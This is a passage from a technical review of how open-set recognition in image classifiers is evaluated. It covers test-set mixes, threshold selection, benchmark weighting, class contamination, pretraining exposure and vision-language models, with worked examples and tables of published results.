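AlexNet is far weaker than current classifiers, so these results are of historical interest only, except that they show how much a mixed score depends on the makeup of the test set. A system that rejects every image beats plain AlexNet here only because unknown images make up 37.5% of the test. With 10,000 unknown images instead of 30,000, that system would handle 16.7% of the images correctly, and plain AlexNet would handle 47.6%.

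Contamination also makes OpenMax's lead less certain. The 2023 audit by Bitterwolf and colleagues found known objects in 26.9% of its sample from the 360 unknown classes. At that rate, about 4,000 of the 15,000 photographs would show a known object, more than the 3,450 images separating OpenMax from softmax.

### An F-measure with a gap in its definition

Bendale and Boult based their main comparison on an F-measure. They preferred it to accuracy because it gives no credit for correctly rejected unknown images, so a system that rejects everything scores zero. It has the same form as F1:

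F = 2 × TP / (2 × TP + FP + FN)

They define true positives (TP) as known images classified correctly, false positives (FP) as known images classified wrongly, and false negatives (FN) as unknown images that the system accepts as known.

The last definition is unusual, because a false negative is normally a known image that the system misses, and an accepted unknown image is a false positive. Swapping the two labels doesn't change the result, since the formula adds FP and FN. More seriously, the definitions omit known images that the system rejects.

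Counts published by Katanyukul and Nakjai (2021) in *Recognition Awareness* show how much the F score depends on whether rejected known images count as errors. They ran OpenMax on a similar mix with newly made fooling images. Among the known images, it labeled 19,981 correctly, mislabeled 4,526 and rejected 25,493. It also accepted 5,272 unknown images. F is 0.80 if the rejected known images are left out and 0.53 if they count as errors.

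Bendale and Boult report an F-measure of 0.595 for OpenMax and 0.407 for a linear method from Scheirer and colleagues. Bendale and Boult's stated definitions don't seem to reproduce their chart. Under those definitions, AlexNet without rejection has a TP of 28,550, an FP of 21,450 and an FN of 30,000, so F is 0.526, but the labels on the chart's vertical axis start at 0.56. The published values probably come from a somewhat different calculation, so comparing them with F-measures from other papers would be unwise.

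### Fooling images and photographs separately

Bendale and Boult also plotted the rejection of fooling images and unknown photographs separately. OpenMax did better than softmax on both, but they acknowledge in their supplement that it is much stronger on fooling images. Some of their example pictures suggest why, and the table gives the probability each method assigned to the class in the second column.

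| Picture | Class | Softmax | OpenMax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseball | Baseball | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Fooling image | Baseball | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Rocks | Baseball | 0.15 | 0.17 |
| Hammerhead shark | Hammerhead | 0.57 | 0.58 |
| Fooling image | Hammerhead | 0.98 | 0.00 |
| Another fish | Hammerhead | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Subway train | Streetcar | 0.52 | 0.64 |

A photo of a real hammerhead raises the logits of other sharks and large fish as well as the hammerhead logit. The search that produces a fooling image raises the probability of one class without reproducing this pattern, so the image's logits are far from the class average. OpenMax detects the mismatch even when softmax gives the class a probability near 1. A subway train, however, looks so much like a streetcar that its logits fit the streetcar pattern, and OpenMax raises the probability of the wrong class.

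A softmax threshold could already reject the rocks and the fish, so OpenMax has less room to improve on it with photographs like these. OpenMax's lead of 3,450 images may come mainly from the fooling images, but the combined total can't show this. If the whole lead came from them, OpenMax would reject 23 percentage points more of the fooling images than softmax, and a test without fooling images would show no advantage.

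### How the mix decides the winner

Suppose detector A rejects 95% of fooling images and 30% of unknown photographs, and detector B rejects 50% and 60%, respectively. The table gives the share of all unknown images that each detector rejects.

| Unknown images in the test | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| 15,000 fooling images and 15,000 photographs | 62.5% | 55.0% |
| 2,000 fooling images and 15,000 photographs | 37.6% | 58.8% |

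Neither detector has changed, but the winner has. If f is the share of unknown images that are fooling images, the two totals are

A = 0.95 × f + 0.30 × (1 − f)

B = 0.50 × f + 0.60 × (1 − f)

A and B perform equally well when fooling images make up 40% of the unknown images (f = 0.4). A performs better above that share and B below it. Fooling images are presumably very rare for an app that identifies garden plants, so B is the better choice there, even though A performs better on the evenly mixed test.

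The mix can also affect how developers tune a method. Bendale and Boult found that fitting OpenMax's curves to more than the 20 largest distances made it reject more unknown images of both kinds, but also more known ones. On their data, 20 gave the best F-measure, but a higher number might have done so if a larger share of the images had been unknown.

### Varying the number of photographs

Katanyukul and Nakjai tested the effect of the mix directly. They compared OpenMax with their own method, Latent Cognizance, using AlexNet for both. The exponential version of Latent Cognizance adds up the exponentials of all the logits and rejects an image if the sum is too low, so it always ranks images the same way as the energy score.

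Each test had the 50,000 validation images and 15,000 fooling images. The researchers made the fooling images by altering random noise until AlexNet gave a chosen class a probability above 90%. The number of unknown photographs varied from 42 to 300 for each of the 360 dropped classes. They scored each system with a measure they call Q1, which averages the mean F1 of the known classes and the F1 of all unknown images together.

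| Unknown photographs | OpenMax | Latent Cognizance |
|---|---|---|
| 15,120 | 0.553 | 0.578 |
| 34,920 | 0.579 | 0.575 |
| 84,960 | 0.602 | 0.591 |
| 108,000 | 0.606 | 0.595 |

Latent Cognizance leads on the first mix, and OpenMax leads on the other three. The leads are small and come from a single network, so they are weak evidence of which method is better. The separate counts are more informative.

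| Result | OpenMax, 15,120 photographs | Latent Cognizance, 15,120 | OpenMax, 108,000 | Latent Cognizance, 108,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fooling images rejected | 91.2% | 95.7% | 98.5% | 100% |
| Unknown photographs rejected | 73.8% | 43.7% | 80.6% | 79.5% |
| Known images rejected | 51.0% | 27.8% | 58.4% | 55.5% |
| Known images accepted and correctly named | 40.0% | 49.1% | 35.6% | 34.6% |

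On the first mix, Latent Cognizance rejects far fewer unknown photographs than OpenMax. It leads on Q1 because it also rejects far fewer known images and so names more of them correctly. The two systems strike different balances between rejecting unknown images and accepting known ones, which a single score does not show.

The rates for each method also change between the two mixes, unlike those of detectors A and B. For each mix, Katanyukul and Nakjai reported each method at the threshold that gave it the best Q1, and that threshold is stricter when the test contains more unknown photographs. The change in which method leads therefore reflects both the mix and the thresholds. To isolate the effect of the mix, they could have kept the thresholds from the first mix and recalculated the scores with more photographs.

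A higher Q1 on a different mix doesn't mean a better system, either. OpenMax's Q1 rose from 0.553 to 0.606 as the mix included more photographs, while the share of known images it named correctly fell from 40.0% to 35.6%. When the researchers left out the known images that AlexNet misnames, OpenMax's Q1 instead fell from 0.758 to 0.726.

### Where ImageNet-A belongs

Of ImageNet-A and ImageNet-O, only ImageNet-O belongs under "unknown", because ImageNet-A shows known classes. An evaluator might confuse the two because they have similar names and both contain photographs that fooled a ResNet-50.

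Suppose an evaluator combines the 7,500 photographs in ImageNet-A with the 2,000 in ImageNet-O and counts every rejection as correct. Classifier C correctly classifies 60% of the ImageNet-A photographs and rejects the rest. Classifier D correctly classifies only 10% of them and rejects the rest. Both reject 70% of the ImageNet-O photographs.

| Treatment of ImageNet-A | Classifier C | Classifier D |
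|---|---|---|
| Filed under "unknown": share of all 9,500 photographs rejected | 46.3% | 85.8% |
| Class rule: share of ImageNet-A accepted | 60% | 10% |
| Error rule: share of correct decisions on ImageNet-A | 100% | 100% |
| Share of ImageNet-A accepted and correctly named | 60% | 10% |

Labelling ImageNet-A as "unknown" makes the much worse classifier appear nearly twice as good, because every photograph that C recognises counts against C.

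Under the class rule, a system should accept every ImageNet-A photograph, including those it misnames, and the evaluator should count the wrong names separately. Under the error rule, it should accept the photographs it names correctly and reject the others. C and D both get a perfect score under this rule, so an evaluator who uses it must also report how many photographs each classifier names correctly.

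Labeling known images as unknown can also reward a common weakness in detectors. In some comparisons in *ImageNet-OOD*, corrupted pictures that the network had classified correctly tended to score even lower than photographs of unknown classes. If the evaluator labeled the corrupted pictures as unknown, their low scores would count as good detection.

Some researchers want a system to detect every kind of change. *Expecting The Unexpected* (2023) introduces BROAD, which combines twelve datasets covering new classes, adversarial attacks, synthetic images, corruptions and pictures that show several classes. Detecting all of these is a sensible goal for a monitor that warns engineers when the input changes. But Spratling objects that this benchmark doesn't measure whether the classifier names known images correctly, so a network that recognises a dog in a blurred photograph gets no credit.

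Adversarially perturbed photographs show known classes too, so they don't belong in the same group as fooling images. They can also be much harder to detect. Katanyukul and Nakjai made 15,000 of them the same way as their fooling images, but started from photographs instead of noise. OpenMax had rejected more than 90% of the fooling images in every mix. When it separated the perturbed photographs from the 50,000 ordinary ones, its AUPR was only 38%, and exponential Latent Cognizance reached 42%. Random scores should give about 23% with these numbers of images, though the researchers measured 32%. They suggest that the fooling images are easier to detect because they were made from noise.

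### Spratling's benchmark of five types

Spratling's benchmark includes known and unknown inputs and specifies a correct response to each. It has versions for classifiers trained on seven datasets, from MNIST to ImageNet-1K, and each version has the same five types of test image. The table lists the contents of the ImageNet-1K version.

| Type | Test images | Classes |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | ImageNet-1K validation photographs | Known |
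| Corrupt | The same photographs with noise, blur, simulated weather and other damage | Known |
| Adversarial | Validation photographs altered by AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks | Known |
| Novel | Textures, iNaturalist and ImageNet-O | Unknown |
| Unrecognisable | Random noise, blobs and photographs scrambled in two ways | Unknown |

ImageNet-O is in the novel group, and Spratling suggests adding ImageNet-A to the clean images, so neither dataset is put in the wrong group. The unrecognisable images don't include fooling images optimised against a network, but Spratling lists these as a possible addition.

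The benchmark follows the error rule. Its measure, the detection accuracy rate, is the share of images on which the system makes the right decision (100% minus the detection error rate). For novel and unrecognisable images, this is the share rejected. Spratling uses MSP as the confidence score and applies one threshold, set to accept 95% of the correctly named clean images, to all five types. The final score is the average of the five rates. Adding another unknown dataset therefore doesn't give unknown images more weight, as it would in the average over datasets that Zhu and colleagues used. Pooling all the images would give the most weight to the largest datasets.

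Testing several types of input together can reveal weaknesses that a test with only one type would miss. On CIFAR-10, training a ResNet-18 on adversarial images raised its rate on such images from 3.6% with ordinary training to 68.6%, but lowered its rate on unrecognisable images from 62.6% to 13.3%. A network trained with PixMix, a technique that blends training pictures with complex patterns, reached 99.7% on unrecognisable images but only 5.6% on adversarial ones.

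Spratling also tested networks from the top of RobustBench, a public ranking of classifiers by their resistance to attacks or corruptions. The table gives the results for ImageNet-1K.

| Network | Trained to resist | Clean | Corrupt | Adversarial | Novel | Unrecognisable | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Corruptions | 80.9% | 74.8% | 15.8% | 37.8% | 58.9% | 53.6% |
| DeiT-base | Corruptions | 85.8% | 74.7% | 32.1% | 46.5% | 99.6% | 67.7% |
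| Swin-L | Attacks | 80.4% | 78.9% | 76.9% | 45.6% | 95.7% | 75.5% |
| ConvNeXt-L | Attacks | 79.8% | 79.3% | 76.1% | 46.7% | 99.0% | 76.2% |

All four networks reject fewer than half of the novel images, although three of them reject over 95% of the unrecognisable ones. ConvNeXt-L's average of 76.2% does not show this gap.

Contamination probably accounts for part of the poor results on novel images. The 2023 audit found known objects in at least a fifth of its samples from Textures and ImageNet-O. Spratling also names the 2021 iNaturalist validation set as a source, rather than the 110 plant species that other researchers usually select. If the benchmark includes the animals in that set, some will belong to ImageNet-1K classes, and a network that classifies them correctly will be marked wrong.

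Spratling concludes that the usual measures greatly overestimate how well systems would reject unknown classes in practice, because results on these measures look much better than the detection accuracy rates. This comparison is not quite fair, because AUROC is not the share of unknown images that a system rejects. On CIFAR-10, the ordinary ResNet-18 has an average AUROC of 92% over the three novel datasets and rejects 74.6% of their images at the chosen threshold, and both figures can be right.

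On known images, the detection accuracy rate can also be well above ordinary accuracy, because it counts rejected mistakes as correct. On CIFAR-100, a ResNet-18 trained on adversarial images classified 57.5% of clean images correctly, but its detection accuracy rate on them was 66.9%.

### The objection to equal weights

Averaging by type prevents the number of images in each type from determining which classifier ranks first, but the choice of types can still affect the ranking. Spratling's five types give known classes three fifths of the weight and unknown classes two fifths. Splitting the unrecognisable images into "noise" and "scrambled photographs" would make them count as two types instead of one.

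The next table applies four sets of weights to Spratling's published results for three of the six RobustBench networks trained on CIFAR-100. ResNet-18 was trained to resist corruptions, and the other two to resist attacks.

| Weights | ResNet-18 | WideResNet-28-10 | XCiT-L12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five types equal | 59.4% | 53.9% | **60.3%** |
| Four types equal, without unrecognisable | 56.1% | **65.4%** | 60.3% |
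| Four types equal, without adversarial | **71.2%** | 51.8% | 60.6% |
| Half for known types, half for unknown types | **59.9%** | 49.4% | 58.1% |

Bold marks the best figure among all six networks. Each of the three networks wins under at least one reasonable set of weights. XCiT-L12 wins under Spratling's equal weights but rejects only 34.2% of novel images, the lowest share among the six, so it is a poor choice for someone who mainly wants to reject photographs of new classes.

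Spratling acknowledges that the benchmark is probably biased towards some models, but argues that it is less biased than tests that leave out types of input. That is a good reason for testing all five types, but not for weighting them equally. A photo app will receive many slightly blurred pictures and almost no pixel noise, so its developers should give the corrupt images much more weight than the unrecognisable ones.

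If an attacker chooses the input, the lowest of the five rates is more useful than any average, because the attacker can keep sending whichever type works best. XCiT-L12 does best on this measure too, since each of the other five CIFAR-100 networks has a rate of about 20% or less on at least one type.

### Reporting results from a mixed test

An evaluator should publish a separate result for each type of input, with the number of images and the response that counted as correct. Raw counts are even better because readers can use them to recalculate the result for their own mix of inputs.

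If the evaluator also wants an overall score, they should weight each type of unknown input by how common it is expected to be in use, and report the weights next to the score. If nobody knows how common each type will be, the evaluator can report the range of weights over which the leading detector stays ahead. For detectors A and B, it would be enough to say that A leads if fooling images make up more than 40% of the unknown inputs.

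All the results should come from one threshold and one set of tuned parameters. A deployed system can't switch to the best threshold for each kind of unknown input, because it has no advance information about whether the next image will be a fooling image or a photograph of an unknown class. Spratling criticises methods that are tuned separately for each unknown dataset for this reason. Combining the best figures from several tests creates the same problem. For example, Latent Cognizance correctly named 49.1% of known images in the test with the fewest photographs and rejected 79.5% of unknown photographs in the test with the most, but at different thresholds. At the threshold where it rejected 79.5%, it correctly named only 34.6% of the known images.

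## Setting the threshold and keeping the unknown classes unseen

A deployed system needs its threshold before the first unknown image arrives, so an evaluator should set it as a developer would have to, without looking at the test images or classes. The same goes for every other choice that affects the result, such as when to stop training.

### The procedure

1. Before training, assign every class to one of three groups (known, negative or unknown) and publish the lists.
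2. Divide the images of known and negative classes between training, validation and test sets. Keep every image of an unknown class for the test.
3. Train the classifier, using only validation images to choose its settings, its confidence score and the point at which to stop.
4. Set one threshold on the validation images.
5. Apply that threshold, unchanged, to every test set.

Palechor and colleagues divided the images this way for their ImageNet protocols. The numbers for P1, where the known classes are dogs, are as follows.

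| Group | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | 116,218 | 29,055 | 5,800 |
| Negative | 69,680 | 17,420 | 3,350 |
| Unknown | 0 | 0 | 8,300 |

Evaluators commonly carry out the fourth step in one of two ways. An evaluator without negative images can choose the threshold that accepts 95% of the known validation images. This requires no assumption about the unknown classes, but it doesn't show how many unknown images the classifier will accept. An evaluator with negative images can choose the threshold that produces the most correct decisions on known and negative images together. It is best to keep some negative classes out of training for this purpose, because a threshold chosen using classes the network has learned to reject will look safer than it is.

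### Choosing a new threshold for each test set

Suppose methods A and B each have two possible thresholds. For each method and threshold, the table shows the share of known images that the method accepts and names correctly, and the share of each of three kinds of unlisted images that it rejects. Sets X and Y are test sets of unknown classes.

| Method and threshold | Known images named correctly | Validation negatives rejected | Set X rejected | Set Y rejected |
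|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, low | 80% | 85% | 90% | 30% |
| A, high | 50% | 92% | 95% | 90% |
| B, low | 78% | 74% | 76% | 70% |
| B, high | 60% | 84% | 86% | 84% |

If known and unknown images are equally common, the share of correct decisions is the average of the two rates. On the validation images, the low threshold is better for both methods, giving 82.5% correct decisions for A and 76% for B. The next table compares keeping that threshold with choosing the better one for each test set.

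| Choice of threshold | A on X | A on Y | A, average | B on X | B on Y | B, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best for each test set | 85% | 70% | 77.5% | 77% | 74% | 75.5% |
| Fixed on validation images | 85% | 55% | 70% | 77% | 74% | 75.5% |

A appears two points better than B when the evaluator chooses a threshold for each set, but is 5.5 points worse when the threshold is fixed. A's low threshold suits X but is badly wrong for Y.

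FPR95 avoids the worst of this problem because its threshold depends only on known images, so it stays the same for every unknown set. But most papers set that threshold on the known test images. Measures that search for the best threshold, such as detection error or maximum F-score, are more misleading because they also use the unknown test images to choose it.

### Operational open-set accuracy

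Cruz, Rabinowitz and colleagues, in *Operational Open-Set Recognition and PostMax Refinement*, turn the procedure into a measure. They start from open-set accuracy at a threshold t:

OSA(t) = α × CCR(t) + (1 − α) × URR(t)

CCR is the share of known images that the system accepts and names correctly. URR, the unknown rejection rate, is the share of unknown images that it rejects. The weight α is usually the share of images that are known, which makes OSA the share of all images that the system handles correctly.

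The evaluator picks the threshold that gives the highest OSA on validation images from the known classes and a "surrogate" set, which stands in for the unknown classes. Operational open-set accuracy (OOSA) is the OSA on the test images at that threshold. Cruz and colleagues reject the aim behind OpenAUC, which was designed not to depend on a threshold, because an engineer has to choose one and an average over all thresholds doesn't help with that choice.

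### How the share of unknown images changes the best threshold

The ten images from the earlier examples show the effect of α. At a threshold of 0.99, CCR is 20% and the system rejects all the unknown images. At 0.80, CCR is 60% and the system rejects 80% of the unknown images. At 0.60, CCR is 80% and it rejects 60%. The table gives OSA at these rates for three mixes.

| Threshold | 10% of images unknown | 50% unknown | 80% unknown |
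|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 28% | 60% | **84%** |
| 0.80 | 62% | **70%** | 76% |
| 0.60 | **78%** | **70%** | 64% |

Lowering the threshold is worthwhile when

α × gain in CCR > (1 − α) × extra share of unknown images accepted

Lowering the threshold from 0.80 to 0.60 raises CCR by 20 points and the share of unknown images accepted by 20 points, so it increases the number of images handled correctly only if more than half of the images are known. Lowering it from 0.99 to 0.80 raises CCR by 40 points for the same increase in accepted unknowns, so it helps if more than a third are known. A developer who expected 80% of images to be unknown would therefore choose 0.99. If only 10% turned out to be unknown, that threshold would handle 28% of images correctly, compared with 78% at 0.60.

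The weights can also reflect how much harm each kind of error does. If 10% of images are unknown, but accepting one does nine times as much harm as losing a correct answer, the two terms have equal weight and the middle column applies.

### Carrying a threshold over to new unknowns

Cruz and colleagues used OOSA to test PostMax, their own confidence score. PostMax divides an image's largest logit by the length of its feature vector, then converts the result to a probability using a curve fitted to correctly classified training images. The conversion hardly changes the ranking of the images, so any improvement in AUROC must come from the division.

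The division helps because unknown images tended to have longer feature vectors than known ones in these large ImageNet networks. In one illustration with 20 images from each source, the average length was 3.5 for photographs of one known class and 5.3 to 5.9 for unknown images that the network assigned to that class. Vaze and colleagues found the opposite on CIFAR-10, so their explanation of why good classifiers reject well may not apply to large networks.

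In the main experiment, the surrogate unknowns came from the Hard ImageNet part of the Semantic Shift Benchmark. In a second experiment, they came from the Easy part, and the Hard part became a test set. The table gives results for Hiera-H, a vision transformer. The last column shows the score a system would get by rejecting every image, calculated from the numbers of images in each test.

| Surrogate | Test set | AUROC, PostMax / MSP | OOSA, PostMax / MSP | Rejecting everything |
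|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | iNaturalist | 96% / 92% | 82.5% / 81.5% | 50% |
| Hard | NINCO | 87% / 83% | 74.0% / 73.9% | 37% |
| Hard | OpenImage-O | 95% / 88% | 86.4% / 81.4% | 64% |
| Hard | Easy | 86% / 79% | 81.8% / 74.0% | 83% |
| Easy | Hard | 77% / 73% | 63.4% / 67.3% | 83% |

PostMax has a higher AUROC than MSP in every row. With a threshold carried over from validation, however, its lead on NINCO almost disappears, and MSP is 3.9 points better on the Hard set. A second network, ConvNeXtV2-H, produced the same reversal. PostMax did worse there despite its better ranking because the threshold was in the wrong place.

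The threshold was probably too lenient for two reasons. It was chosen using easy unknowns, which are a poor guide to hard ones. The share of unknown images also rose from half in validation to 83% in the test, and a higher share calls for a stricter threshold. Cruz and colleagues acknowledge both influences and report that harder surrogates generally work better.

OOSA has the same weakness as other measures that depend on the mix of known and unknown images. A useless system that rejects everything would score higher on OOSA than both methods in the last two rows. Publishing CCR and URR next to OOSA makes this easy to see. Contamination, which is heavy in both the Easy and the Hard part, also affects these results. When the surrogate set contains known objects, rejecting them counts as a success in the threshold search.

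The paper reports very small p-values for PostMax's advantage in the main experiment. These come from repeating the test with five groups of known images, so they are little evidence of how PostMax would do on other unknown classes.

### Choosing when to stop training

Developers usually save a network at several points during training and keep the version with the best validation accuracy. Accuracy ignores rejection, so Palechor and colleagues designed a validation measure that also uses negative images. For K known classes,

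known part = average probability of the correct class, over known images

negative part = average of (1 − largest known-class probability + 1/K), over negative images

The measure is the average of the two parts. With K classes and no background output, the largest probability can't be lower than 1/K, so adding 1/K makes a perfect score equal to 1. A network with a background output can give all known classes a probability of zero, so the 1/K is left out.

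If a network with ten known classes gives the correct classes probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4 on three known images, the known part is their average, 0.7. If its largest probabilities on two negative images are 0.3 and 0.5, the negative part is the average of 0.8 and 0.6, also 0.7. The validation measure is therefore 0.7.

Palechor and colleagues compared the version this measure selected with the final version, which was trained for 120 epochs (passes through the training images). The table gives CCR when the system accepts 1% of the unknown test images, first for the final version and then for the selected one.

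| Protocol | Softmax, final / selected | Background, final / selected | Entropic, final / selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 32.6% / 54.3% | 34.2% / 42.0% | 40.9% / 53.5% |
| P2 | 18.9% / 13.4% | 11.1% / 15.6% | 23.3% / 22.3% |
| P3 | None / 23.9% | 24.1% / 24.3% | 29.8% / 26.6% |

The measure helped all three kinds of training on P1, where the unknown classes are far from the known ones. Elsewhere it helped some and hurt others. For plain softmax it always stopped early, after 15 to 39 epochs, because a network that never trains on negative images becomes more confident about them as training continues. Palechor and colleagues recommend it only for networks that train on negative classes.

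Bisgin and colleagues later dropped the measure and trained every network for 120 epochs, arguing that no single validation measure suits every method. A fixed training length is simple and treats all methods alike, but it badly hurts plain softmax on P1. Choosing a stopping point separately for each method is fairer, provided the choice uses only validation images.

### Negative classes and new unknowns

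Bisgin and colleagues tested each network on new photographs of the negative classes and on the unknown classes. The table gives CCR when the system accepts 10% of the images it should reject, with MSP as the score.

| Protocol | Training | Tested on negative classes | Tested on unknown classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | Softmax | 44.1% | 55.0% |
| P1 | Background | 61.9% | 54.7% |
| P1 | Entropic | 68.4% | 66.7% |
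| P2 | Softmax | 33.9% | 44.0% |
| P2 | Background | 46.8% | 39.7% |
| P2 | Entropic | 60.6% | 47.6% |
| P3 | Softmax | 43.3% | 54.0% |
| P3 | Background | 55.8% | 54.9% |
| P3 | Entropic | 65.6% | 56.8% |

Entropic training beats plain softmax by 22 to 27 points on negative classes, but by much less on unknown classes. An evaluator who tested only on new photographs of the negative classes would greatly overestimate the benefit.

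The softmax rows are a control because those networks never trained on negative images. For them, the negative classes are about ten points harder than the unknown ones in every protocol. The other two kinds of training do better on negative classes because they have learned those classes, not because the classes are easier.

Settings tuned on negative classes may also fail to carry over to unknown ones. The Extreme Value Machine models how far each known class lies from the others, and Bisgin and colleagues tuned it on negative validation images. On P1 with entropic training, its CCR at the 1% limit was 17.6% for negative classes and 3.1% for unknown ones, while untuned MSP reached 60.5% and 40.8%. OpenMax, tuned the same way, did well on both in P1, with 62.7% and 58.6%. It compares images only with others of the same class, and Bisgin and colleagues suggest this makes it less dependent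 on which negative classes the developer had.

*LORD*, by Koch, Riess and Köhler, makes the distinction part of its benchmark. It calls an evaluation "biased" if the test includes the negative classes used in training, and "unbiased" if it includes only new ones. Training on negative classes improved results by up to 30% in the biased tests, but generally by less in the unbiased ones.

A biased test is still right for some applications. Koch and colleagues give the example of face recognition at an airport, where the background faces may well be of the same kinds as in training. They recommend the unbiased test for unlocking a phone, since anyone could pick the phone up. An evaluator should report the two results separately.

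### When an "unknown" class stays in the fitting data

After the classifier is trained, some detectors, such as the Mahalanobis distance and the nearest-neighbour score, learn what known images look like from a collection of them. If that collection still includes the designated unknown class, the detector learns to treat that class's images as known.

*Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) describes such a case in a benchmark of scanned documents. The evaluation treated memos as unknown because they resemble other documents and so should be hard to reject. But the network had trained on memos, and the fitting data also included them. The detector switched off parts of the network in 25 ways and measured how unusual the resulting changes in the network's features were. The detector's AUROC was 32.6%, far below the 50% expected from guessing.

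For example, suppose a detector scores each document by its distance from the nearest fitted one, and three known test documents lie at distances of 2, 3 and 4. Two memos lie at 1 and 2.5 because the fitting data contain other memos much like them. If we pair each known document with each memo, the known document is closer in only one of the six pairs, so AUROC is 17%. With memos removed from the fitting data, the two memos might lie at 6 and 7, and AUROC would be 100%.

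Balachandran then removed memos from both the training and the fitting data, and retrained the network. The table gives AUROCs averaged over five training runs. The method in the last row is a diagnostic rather than a detector, since it is trained on images labelled "known" and "unknown".

| Method | Memos left in | Memos removed |
|---|---|---|
| Detector under test | 32.6% | 91.1% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 55.5% | 93.7% |
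| Nearest neighbours | 63.4% | 92.4% |
| Linear classifier trained with labels | 100.0% | 98.5% |

The last row suggests a way to find the error without retraining. A network usually separates a class it has trained on cleanly from the others, so a classifier with labels can pick that class out almost perfectly. A detector fitted to the class still treats it as normal. Balachandran therefore flags a class if the labelled classifier's AUROC is at least 95% and the better of the two standard detectors is below 65%. A class that is new but hard should fail the first condition. For example, one computer-hardware topic in a text benchmark had detector AUROCs of 51% to 60%, but the labelled classifier reached only 88%.

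To test the rule, Balachandran deliberately left classes in the fitting data of four networks trained on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100. The rule flagged 18 of 20 such cases and wrongly flagged one of 32 clean ones. Both misses involved the CIFAR-10 cat class. The false alarm occurred on a CIFAR-100 network with CIFAR-10 as the unknown set, a hard pair because the two datasets have similar content.

A second, more reliable check is to remove the suspect class from the fitting data, refit the detector and compare the results. In the 20 deliberate cases, the better detector's AUROC was 25% to 78% with the class included and 81% to 100% without it. However, refitting corrects only the second stage. The network was still trained on the class and can predict it, so the class is still known under the class rule. A valid test requires retraining the network without the class or choosing another class that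 was never in the training data.

This is a preprint by a single author, and the 52 cases come from only four networks, so the error rates are rough. When applied to the network's ordinary features, the first check flagged the memos, the case that inspired it, in only two of five runs. The explanation of the original fault is much better supported, because removing the class restored every detector to normal.

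Among 24 combinations of network and standard unknown dataset, the rule flagged only that same CIFAR pair. The error seems to be mainly a risk for evaluators who make their own splits. An AUROC well below 50% is a good reason to check the class lists before concluding that the detector is at fault, although it can have other causes, such as known images in an unusual artistic style.

### Exposure through pretraining

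A class that is on neither the known nor the negative list can still have been in the network's earlier training data. Developers often start with a network already trained on a larger collection, then replace its last layer and train it on the known classes. This is why Hendrycks and colleagues advised against using ImageNet-O to test models trained on the full ImageNet database. Several strong classifiers have been trained on that database. One of them, EVA02-L, still makes errors on ImageNet-O, so the test isn't trivial for it, though contamination may explain many of those errors.

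Whether an exposed class still counts as unknown is a matter of dispute. Koch and colleagues argue that it does. They split CIFAR-100 into 60 known, 20 negative and 20 unknown classes, and took features from a network pretrained on ImageNet, which they acknowledge had already seen all the CIFAR-100 classes. They give three reasons for still calling the test open-set:

- CIFAR images have a very different resolution from ImageNet photographs.
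- Further training on the 60 known classes makes a network forget some of what it learned before.
- The final classifier trains only on the features of CIFAR images and never sees ImageNet.

The first reason is weak because developers use pretrained networks in the hope that their features will work on other kinds of pictures. The second is plausible, but it requires measuring how much the network forgets. The third is true of the final classifier, but not of the features it receives. If earlier training trained the network to separate foxes from dogs, its features may still separate them after "fox" is removed from the label list.

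A practical argument also supports Koch and colleagues' position. People use the pretrained system, so if pretraining helps it reject foxes, they benefit. Under the class rule, the right response to a fox is the same whatever the pretraining data contained. But the result can mislead an evaluator who uses it to predict performance on classes that nobody has collected. A system may reject foxes well because it was pretrained on them, and do much worse on an animal missing from that data.

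How much an evaluator can check depends on the pretraining data:

- If the earlier training used a published label list, compare it with the unknown classes. Include broader and narrower names, since a network trained on "fox" has also seen red foxes.
- If the images are public, search them for copies and near-copies of the test photographs.
- If the developer has not released the data, no search can show that a class was absent. Photographs of objects that first appeared after the data were collected are the safest choice.

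An evaluator can also estimate how much the exposure helps by comparing two networks on two groups of unknown classes. Suppose, for illustration, that a pretrained network accepts 20% of images from unknown classes that were on its earlier label list and 35% of images from similar unknown classes that were not. The same design trained only on the known classes accepts 50% and 52%. Pretraining lowered the error by 30 points on the exposed classes and 17 points on the others, so about 13 of the 30 points probably come from exposure and the rest from better features in general.

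The cleanest solution is to use a network that has had no exposure to the unknown classes. Cruz and colleagues used large networks trained only on ImageNet-1K, which is sufficient when the unknown classes are outside ImageNet-1K. In the protocols of Palechor and colleagues, the unknown classes are themselves ImageNet-1K classes, so a standard ImageNet-1K network has already been trained on them with labels. An evaluator therefore has to train a new network for each protocol, as Bisgin and colleagues did.

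### Removing the correct name from a vision-language model's list

Exposure is hardest to rule out for vision-language models, which train on huge collections of web pictures and captions. In *Open-Set Recognition in the Age of Vision-Language Models*, Miller, Sünderhauf and colleagues (2024) define a class as unknown to these models if its name is not on the list the user supplies, whether or not the training data included that class.

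An evaluator can use any labelled dataset to test whether a model rejects unknown classes by removing the correct name from the model's options. With ImageNet-1K, the evaluator shows the model each validation photograph twice, first with all 1,000 names and then without the correct one. Every name the model gives in the second run is an error. A good confidence score should be high for correct answers in the first run and low for all answers in the second.

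Removing the correct class name can leave the model confident in a wrong one. Suppose a photograph of a dog has logits of 4 for "dog", 2 for "cat" and 1 for "horse". With "dog" removed, softmax divides the probability between the other two, and the probability of "cat" rises from 11% to 73%.

Miller and colleagues tested six models. They also tried adding 2,500 random strings, such as "braxl", to the list, and counted it as a rejection when the model chose one. The third column of the table, calculated from their published precision figures, gives the share of second-run answers that the system accepts when its threshold keeps 95% of the correct first-run answers. The last two columns use no threshold.

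| Model | Accuracy, full list | Wrong names accepted at the threshold | Accuracy with random strings | Wrong names given with random strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 62.1% | 69% | 57.3% | 70% |
| ALIGN | 65.2% | 67% | 61.2% | 75% |
| CoCa | 63.4% | 71% | 58.2% | 69% |
| ImageBind | 76.8% | 65% | 68.4% | 46% |
| SigLIP | 75.7% | 66% | 69.0% | 52% |
| LanguageBind | 78.5% | 62% | 69.1% | 42% |

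All six models accept more than 60% of the wrong names at that threshold. A stricter threshold would reject too many correct answers. With equal numbers of photographs in the two runs, LanguageBind would have to reject almost 90% of its correct answers for 95% of the answers it accepts to be correct. All six models date from 2024 or earlier, so these figures don't describe current models.

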